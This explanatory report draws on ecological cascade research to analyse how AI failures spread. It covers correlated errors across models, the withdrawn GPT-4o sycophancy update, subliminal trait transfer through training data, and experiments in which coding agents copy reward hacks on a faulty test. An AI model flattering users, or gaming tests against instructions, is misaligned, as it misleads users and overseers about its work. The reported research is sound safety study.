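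They make the same argument about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940. The bridge bounced in the wind, so engineers added supports. About 45 minutes before the collapse, a cable band slipped and the deck began to twist. The wind amplified the twisting, and the supports failed because their designers had not allowed for this interaction.

For fires, the evidence is less complete. During the Hayman Fire's great run, earlier burns and thinning had little effect on how fast or how far it advanced. Peters and colleagues conclude that fire and weather together had overwhelmed any differences in fuel. But USDA Forest Service investigators point out that the fire met no treated areas while it was small, so it provides no evidence of how well treatments work at earlier stages. Few areas had been treated recently, and large treated areas did better than narrow fuel breaks, which burning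 debris could easily cross. The case supports the claim that small treatments fail once a fire is large. It is plausible that they would have succeeded earlier, but the support for that comes from other evidence, including simulations and experience with vaccination.

The practical advice is to reduce connectivity before a disturbance starts, which doesn't always require treating the whole landscape. For example, thinning trees in scattered small patches can limit large fires because it breaks up the routes along which fire spreads.

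### Why extrapolation misleads

Suppose lightning ignites ten separate patches of a forest each year, and each burning patch ignites R others on average, where R is the reproduction number. While R is below one and there is plenty of unburned forest, the expected total is 10/(1 − R) patches. That is about 11 patches when R is 0.1 and 20 when R is 0.5. When R is 0.9, the total is 100, whereas a straight line through the first two points would give about 29. If R is above one, the fire keeps growing until it runs short of forest or something else changes.

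Someone who has just seen a blow-up may make the opposite error, assuming that every new fire will spread that fast and ordering extreme measures against one that would have gone out by itself. Peters and colleagues accept straight-line extrapolation within a stage but object to applying the rate from one stage to another.

The 2007 paper gives a rule for when researchers can simply add up local results. If patches pass nothing to one another, researchers can measure a sample and scale up the result, first sorting the patches into similar groups if they differ. If seeds, soil or fire move between patches, researchers also need to know how much moves, how fast and in which direction. Movement does not always make things worse. A tsunami, for example, loses height as it travels, and coral reefs affected how hard the 2004 tsunami hit different parts of the Sri Lankan coast.

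By inference, the same rule applies to single-scale analysis of AI. A developer can multiply a model's failure rate by the number of runs only if deployments do not affect one another.

### Can one collapse cause another?

The fires and the desert each involve one kind of collapse growing larger. In *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, Juan Rocha and three co-authors examined whether a regime shift in one kind of ecosystem can help cause a different regime shift elsewhere. They studied 30 kinds of regime shift, ranging from the loss of kelp forests to the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet. Each kind has a diagram of causes, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second. At least one published paper supports each arrow, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Contagious collapses* (2018).

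The researchers then combined the diagrams two at a time. They counted a domino effect when a variable inside one shift's feedback loop was also an outside driver of the other shift. For example, trees in a rainforest return water to the air, and some of it falls again as rain, which keeps the trees alive. If the forest turns into savanna, this loop weakens and less rain reaches distant mountain forests, which can put them under stress. The researchers counted a hidden feedback when the combined diagram contained a loop that neither diagram had alone.

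This method linked 45% of pairs, but that is the share of pairs with a possible route between them, not the chance that one collapse will cause another. An arrow shows that an effect exists somewhere, but not that it is strong. The arrows in a path may come from studies in different places. If a path has four arrows and each effect is present at half of all sites, independently of the others, the whole path exists at one site in sixteen.

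About one in ten pairs of ecosystems had a domino effect, a hidden feedback and a shared driver. If both ecosystems in such a pair collapsed, the order of events alone would not show that one had caused the other.

The direction of the links also matters. Rocha and his co-authors expected domino effects to run mainly from large, slow systems to small, fast ones. They found weak support for the slow-to-fast pattern and none for the large-to-small one. A link from a melting ice sheet to a coastal marsh runs from large to small, the opposite of a spark that becomes a regional fire. The 45% is therefore little help in judging how often small collapses grow into large ones. It better supports the more modest claim that people who study one ecosystem at a time will miss many connections worth checking.

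### Are thresholds common?

Some ecologists doubt that thresholds are common enough to be useful, and the dispute has at times been bitter. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022) quotes one group accusing another of promoting "pernicious policies", and the second calling that critique "vitriolic".

The most substantial challenge to the idea that thresholds are common came in 2020. A team led by Helmut Hillebrand pooled 36 meta-analyses, covering about 4,600 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common, the responses should suddenly become more varied once the pressure passed a certain level, or should fall into two separate clusters. The response changed with the pressure in 23 of the 36 datasets, but only three showed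 variation increasing in a way that fitted a threshold, and none showed two clusters. Stronger pressure mostly produced gradually larger and more varied effects, and even weak pressure sometimes had large effects.

But pooling can hide thresholds. Imagine a hundred lakes, each of which turns murky abruptly at its own level of pollution, with those levels spread evenly between 50 and 150. A quarter of the lakes are murky at a pollution level of 75, half at 100, and three quarters at 125. The total rises in a straight line even though each lake changes abruptly. Hillebrand's team confirmed the problem in simulations, where moderate random variation was enough to hide real thresholds. They concluded that a threshold nobody can detect is a poor basis for policy.

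Defenders of thresholds replied in 2021 that pooled data cannot overturn well-studied individual cases, and that a possible threshold gives managers reason to be careful even if they don't know where it is. Hillebrand's team accepted that the individual cases are real, but answered that studies that find no threshold are hard to publish, so a list of positive cases does not show how common thresholds are. They also warned that official limits tend to become targets. Fishing quotas, for example, drift towards the upper end of the range scientists recommend.

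Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. Norberg and colleagues distinguish the number of cases that support a theory (*n*) from the share of all relevant cases that support it (*n/N*). Decades of work on lakes and reefs have increased *n*, while Hillebrand's team tried to estimate *n/N*.

In *Ocean warming drives abrupt declines in fish productivity at global scale*, Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues examined the histories of 315 fish stocks separately to avoid blurring the cases together. They found at least one abrupt shift in productivity in 25.7% of the stocks, and about half of the shifts were improvements. The result depends heavily on the method, since dropping a confirmation step raised the share to 51%. Abrupt change is therefore fairly common in fisheries, but only 11 of the 42 stocks with an abrupt decline went on to collapse, probably because many fisheries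 cut their catches as fish become scarcer. An abrupt shift also need not involve a threshold, because a sudden change in the sea could cause the shift.

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test: a true tipping point needs a feedback strong enough to sustain itself, a threshold, and a new state that persists. The strength of the feedback works like the reproduction number, because a change sustains itself only if each unit of it leads to at least one more. The paper reports that 1°C of Arctic warming melts enough sea ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5°C. If that ratio holds at every round, the warming levels off at a total of 1.4 to 2°C, so the feedback amplifies it seriously but does not sustain itself.

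They also argue that thresholds move. The Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees in one climate and collapse after losing a fifth in another, so a single figure for its threshold is misleading. Thresholds may also be more common in some places than in others. Osland, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological thresholds and transformations due to climate change*, suggest that they matter most in harsh environments such as deserts and coral reefs, where a few species support everything else and already live close to their limits. This hypothesis would help explain why ecologists who work in different places disagree.

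The dispute weakens the four-stage framework less than it might seem to, because the two groups mean different things by a threshold. Hillebrand's team looked for a level of outside pressure at which ecosystems respond differently, while Peters and colleagues mean a moment in a single event when a new process takes over and the spread speeds up. The Hayman Fire clearly had such a moment. The dispute is still a reason against applying one system's threshold to another, or assuming that a threshold exists at all. For AI, it is sensible to start by assuming that harm grows gradually with use unless measurements show a jump.

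### The four stages in AI terms

The translation below from ecology to AI is an inference. A deployment corresponds to a patch of trees, and a platform provides many of the connections between patches. The match is imperfect because a shared driver, such as a bad model update, can break many deployments at once without the failure crossing the second threshold. The order in which deployments fail helps distinguish these cases, since a spreading failure follows the links between deployments, while a shared driver affects them regardless of those links.

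The last stage needs a similar check. A market panic that began before the AI failure, like the wind that was already blowing in Colorado, may make matters worse but is not evidence of feedback.

| Stage | In a wildfire | In AI | What would show that a failure had crossed the threshold into this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Lightning ignites one tree | One agent makes a mistake, such as deleting a failing test | There is no threshold before this stage. The fault occurs at its usual rate and ends with the run |
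| 2. Spread within a patch | Fire moves from tree to tree | Other agents in the same deployment copy the fault from shared code, notes or messages | Each affected run leads to more than one other on average, including runs in which the original trigger was absent |
| 3. Spread between patches | Fire moves from patch to patch | The fault reaches other deployments through a platform, for example in a shared software package | Deployments fail in an order that follows the links between them, and each passes the fault to more than one other on average |
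| 4. Feedback with broad-scale forces | The fire creates its own wind | Reactions to the failure cause more failures, as when banks suspend card payments and customers overload the alternatives | Organisations with no link to the faulty software begin to fail after those reactions start, and failures continue after engineers have removed the fault |

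## Why can many AI deployments fail at the same time?

The four stages describe failures that spread. Deployments can also fail together because of a shared cause, such as a bad model update. The risk then depends on how often deployments share a cause of failure, which can be harder to see than a link between them.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose ten deployments each fail in 1% of trials. If they fail independently, all ten fail together with probability 0.01¹⁰, or once in 10²⁰ trials. Suppose instead that a tenth of each deployment's failures come from a shared cause that makes all ten fail at once. Each deployment still fails 1% of the time, but the shared cause occurs in 0.1% of trials, so all ten fail together about once in 1,000 trials.

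Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If a common cause hits all *m* systems with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability α₀, the chance that all of them fail is

β(m) = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

In the example, π is 0.001 and α₀ is about 0.009.

| Number of deployments | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
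|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 999 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second deployment helps a lot, but the other eight add almost nothing, because π does not shrink as *m* grows. The common cause makes failures happen together without changing their average number. This hardly matters for ten recipe apps, but it matters a great deal for ten banks, because when they all fail at once, customers cannot switch to one that still works.

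The correlation between any two deployments in this example is only about 0.1, which is easy to dismiss. Chen also proves that pairwise figures alone cannot determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, three models might each be wrong on half of a set of questions, with every pair wrong together on a quarter of it. If the questions are divided into four equal parts, all three models could be wrong on one part and a different model wrong alone on each of the others. Alternatively, no model could be wrong on one part and a different pair wrong on each of the others. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, but all three models fail together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

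### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this stage of training, the model writes answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery until then.

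Most of OpenAI's test results looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and a model that has learned in training to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. The product and one of its safety checks therefore probably had a common cause of failure.

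The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), which removed much of the problem. The full withdrawal began on Monday and took about 24 hours, ending some five days after the rollout started. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Not all of them would have used the new version in those few days, but if only one in 10,000 of those who did had acted on bad advice, that would have been up to 50,000 people.

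Having a single model also made the repair quick, because one change to the system prompt could reach every ChatGPT conversation. When a fault spreads by copying itself, engineers have to find the copies.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

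Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so a buyer would have gained almost no variety by choosing both.

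Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to each option, so two nearly undecided models do not count as opposites. Chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42.

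Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both test sets.

Those studies cover models from early 2025 or before. For a 2026 paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

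effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar judges cannot raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. Some of the 51 shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

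Answers to math problems are less open to dispute. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Based on the pairwise correlations, all the models would be expected to fail together on about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction, which a common cause of failure would explain.

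Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, none was missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but ten were after Chen removed the answer options. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, and real work seldom comes with options.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models that get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong will make errors on the same questions, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how able each AI model is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the statistical model predicted. The finding carries extra weight because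 Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

But this correction may remove real similarity between models, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analyzed alone. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers concluded that the data could not show whether difficulty or shared blind spots were the right explanation. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty is not the full explanation.

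The dispute matters less to someone who depends on ten deployments, because a task that is hard for every model is itself a shared cause of failure, and all ten will tend to fail on it. It matters more for choosing a remedy. A model with different training may catch errors caused by a blind spot the other models got from similar training data, but it won't help if the task is hard for any model. In that case, the firm needs a different kind of check.

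### When does it matter that errors coincide?

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

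Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm across a whole field makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere, and conclude that the practice is less harmful than its critics suppose. Part of the simulation supports them. When each firm had one vacancy and moved down its list if its first choice went elsewhere, applicants who found work got jobs at firms they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The best-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. But this result depends on the market adjusting after the first round of decisions, whereas customers have nowhere else to go if ten payment systems stop at once.

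Coding may be an intermediate case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that scores fell more from the public leaderboard to the private one in programming competitions with more similar entries. It also found that AI assistance can standardise programmers' tools while their strategies stay varied, so more AI-written code need not mean more shared failures.

### Traits that pass through training data

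Models can also share a trait because one of them helped train the other. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train the student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

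Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that copying the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights in the same direction as copying its trait would. This requires both models to start from the same weights, as *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out. The student in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also starts from the teacher's base model.

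Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student learns. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a grid of original weights, and B and A are two thin grids whose product is the correction. α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* is the width of the thin grids. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate ranks, and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

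The system prompt mattered too. Before training, one model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues saw the effect in small Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

There are reasons to take the effect seriously, even though these conditions make it look fragile. Cloud and colleagues found it more reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that handle images, where it grew stronger with more of the teacher's data. Draganov and colleagues found a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a dataset of concise answers passed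 biases between different model families. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias in the data.

Suppose a developer uses one older model to write training data for several new ones. If a trait passed to all of them, that would be a domino effect between the models, and the trait would then be a shared driver for every product built on them. This is an inference, since Nief and colleagues tested the transfer of fondness for animals, trees and bands. It is unclear how often a dangerous trait would pass this way in commercial training.

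### Shared suppliers

Two products can use unrelated models and still run on the same cloud. A report by the University of St.Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group, announced in *AI Resilience* (2026), found that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses. Failures could therefore affect many businesses and even whole industries.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year and rarely more than 20. If a tenth of each firm's risk instead comes from a shared cause that makes all the firms fail together, the average is still ten, but about once in a thousand years all 1,000 firms will claim, and premiums based on the average would not cover those claims.

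The evidence that one supplier's failure has already stopped several AI providers is weak. *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), published in September by the newsletter The Business Index, reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all gone down on the same day and blamed shared cloud infrastructure. The cause is uncertain because this is a second-hand account, not an incident report from one of the companies. A domino effect could look similar, because when one chatbot stops, its users may switch to the others and overload them. Exact outage times would help distinguish the two, since services on a failed cloud should stop within minutes of one another, while overload should come later and be worst for the services that received the most users.

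### Does using several providers solve the problem?

Having a second model provider protects against some failures. A firm could have avoided the April 2025 GPT-4o update by switching to another company's model. A second provider also protects against an outage at the first, unless a supplier they both depend on has failed.

Using several providers gives less protection against errors of judgement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired up 15 open-weight models from five families as checkers of the same claims. The danger is that both checkers accept a false claim, because then neither raises an alarm. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at a rate of

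p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In one set of tests, the researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the rate at which both accept the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each checker's error rate to 15% while leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. An accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a weaker one from a different family.

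When one model grades another's answers, it can favour models from its own family. Goel and colleagues found that a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, against 67% for a Llama model that was more accurate. Judge models also favoured other companies' models that made mistakes similar to their own.

Majority voting among models often works less well than expected for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In Chen's tests, the majority vote of three models usually did worse than the best of the three, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen matched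 the models for quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by about 2.7 percentage points.

The results for software are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would if the models failed independently.

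Models from different providers can still fail on the same tasks, because providers train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models. A firm can find out whether a second provider would help by giving both models the same sample of its own work and counting the tasks on which both fail. The sample has to be large to measure rare failures. If 3,000 tasks produce no joint failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which is the rate at which all ten deployments failed in the opening example. The firm would also need to repeat the test whenever either provider updates its model.

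## How does misbehaviour spread from one AI agent to others?

Misbehaviour that agents pick up from one another can start with a single agent and keep growing, whereas a bad update does its damage in one step, to every deployment that receives it. How far the misbehaviour spreads depends mostly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other agents that pick it up from each affected agent.

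### What R predicts

Suppose one agent starts to cheat and R is 0.8. On average it leads 0.8 other agents to cheat, those lead 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

When R is below one, every such chain eventually dies out, though a few grow long first. When R is above one, the sum has no limit, so the final size depends on the population. In a simple, well-mixed one, any agent can meet any other and each can be affected only once. If a share z is eventually affected, the chance that an agent escapes all contact with them is e^(−Rz), so

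z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

At R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.58, so an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of the population. If all agents are equally infectious, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out before taking hold about 42% of the time.

In real outbreaks, some cases often infect many more people than others do. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, analysed monkeypox cases from the 1980s and found that each patient infected 0.30 others on average (R = 0.30), but that this number varied widely between patients. With that much variation, an outbreak with R = 1.5 would still die out about 82% of the time, because most first cases infect nobody. An agent whose notes every other agent reads could create similar variation among AI agents, so a long run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that R is below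 one.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits R for AI agents into two factors: the number of agents that receive work from an affected agent before it recovers or is reset, and the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour. If that chance is 20%, R is 0.8 when an affected agent passes work to four others and about 1.5 when it passes work to seven or eight. The same model can therefore be safe in one deployment and start outbreaks in another, so the paper treats R as something to measure in each deployment. Its experiments covered only a single handoff and did not show a cascade.

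When R is below one, the sizes of past incidents are enough to estimate it. If the average incident involves *s* agents, the estimate is 1 − 1/s. A hundred incidents that affected 125 agents in total would give 0.2. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith showed that tracing who infected whom would give the same best estimate. But small incidents are easy to miss, and missing them makes the estimate too high. A shared cause that affects many agents at once also raises the estimate.

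### Cheating in teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents influence one another. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

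The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments, so Vaid fixed the designs and main analyses in advance. It counts 20,111 agents from six commercial models, but it counts an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt its teammates too, so this gap could partly reflect a shared cause. Vaid therefore also planted records and changed one feature at a time. One of these experiments varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

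| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's high rate of cheating with no cheat in view probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they received that sentence and nothing else from a team, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence also helps explain why a third of agents in the live teams cheated in the first round without any planted example.

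Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This is likely because a rejected cheat still shows agents how to cheat, even though it no longer suggests that cheating is allowed.

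The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. Most of the effect therefore depended on having the earlier conversation.

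Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' previous code and no code was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

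Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating. In that first round, about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (11%) cheated, but only six agents could see the planted cheater, so most of the early cheating must have started some other way. Seeing honest code fail seems to matter. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The networks therefore show that cheating can become common from a small start, but they don't give a clean estimate of R. The planted records are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

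### When honest work crowds out a cheat

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did estimate R. They trained small open models until they cheated, then showed their passing programs to agents without that training. The new agents' passing programs went to the next agents, and so on for six steps. The examples always came from other tasks, so an agent had to adopt the strategy and could not just copy an answer. While cheats are rare,

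R = kθ/u

where *k* is the number of earlier programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it passes when none is. The formula assumes that agents see a random selection of passing programs and never start cheating unprompted.

R falls when agents solve more tasks honestly, because honest programs take up places that cheating programs could have filled. Suppose an agent sees five programs and θ is 10%. If it can solve 90% of its tasks honestly, R is about 0.56 and cheating fades. If it can solve only 30%, R is about 1.67 and cheating spreads, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat.

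The experiments fitted this pattern. Across all tasks, honest work generally diluted the cheats. But on tasks that an agent could solve at most half the time, agents in several chains kept cheating after the original source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. The estimated R was above one when programs carried such comments. R can therefore change during an outbreak if the cheats or the comments that accompany them change.

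Misbehaviour can also weaken as it spreads. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. Many lost their original content after several retellings, even when some version of the message kept spreading. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and the researchers concluded that such ideas pose a "real but currently limited risk".

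Hu and colleagues' ranking of models differs sharply from Vaid's. After seeing ten programs from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models were the ones that copied. The two studies used different model versions and cheats, so resistance to one cheat is probably a poor guide to resistance to another. A model's first attempt is also a poor guide to its later ones. When GPT-5.5 failed and received the test results, it then cheated in up to 30% of those cases.

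### One contact or a critical mass?

A constant R assumes simple contagion, in which each contact is a separate chance to pass something on and one can be enough. In complex contagion, an agent changes only after several others have, so spread needs a critical mass. One exponent captures the difference. If a share I of the agents is affected, new cases appear at the rate

βIʰ(1 − I)

where β sets the overall speed. When *h* is 1, doubling the affected share doubles the pressure on everyone else. When *h* is 2, doubling it quadruples the pressure, so a small group has very little effect. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted this equation to alarm spreading through a simulated evacuation. The best fit reduced to simple contagion, with no sign of a critical mass.

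Vaid's results also suggest simple contagion, since a single accepted cheat had most of the effect. If each cheat had an equal and independent chance of persuading an agent, three of them would have raised Terra's rate to about 89%. The observed rate was 68%, so later cheats added less than expected. If agents needed a critical mass of cheats, later ones would have added more than expected. One contact can also be enough in Hu and colleagues' formula and in the work on self-spreading ideas. However, agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' long chains met only in pairs, so those chains could not have revealed a need for several contacts.

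Beliefs can spread differently. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents running on a small model how many of ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The agents' acceptance rose steeply once enough peers agreed. For a plausible forecast, this took about three expert peers or nine unreliable ones.

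In networks of 30 agents, beliefs reached an average of 67% of agents when the links were clustered and 43% when they were random. Clusters help complex contagion because an agent's neighbours can convince one another and then all repeat the same claim to it. Vaid found the opposite for cheating, with 26% in clustered networks and 34% in random ones. That pattern fits simple contagion, but the comparison had little statistical power.

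The agents' instructions also mattered. Agents told to be credulous accepted a claim after hearing it from one peer, while those told to be sceptical never did. The same model can therefore show either kind of contagion, and its test results under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

### Who needs to be in the minority?

The clearest case of a critical mass concerns conventions. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to say the same word. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Once every agent had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always said the other word, and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

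In the most uneven network, a few agents had many links and about half had only four or five. The position of the committed agents made a large difference:

| Where the committed agents were | Median share of agents needed | Their approximate share of all words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 16% |
| Random positions | 16% | 16% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 17% |

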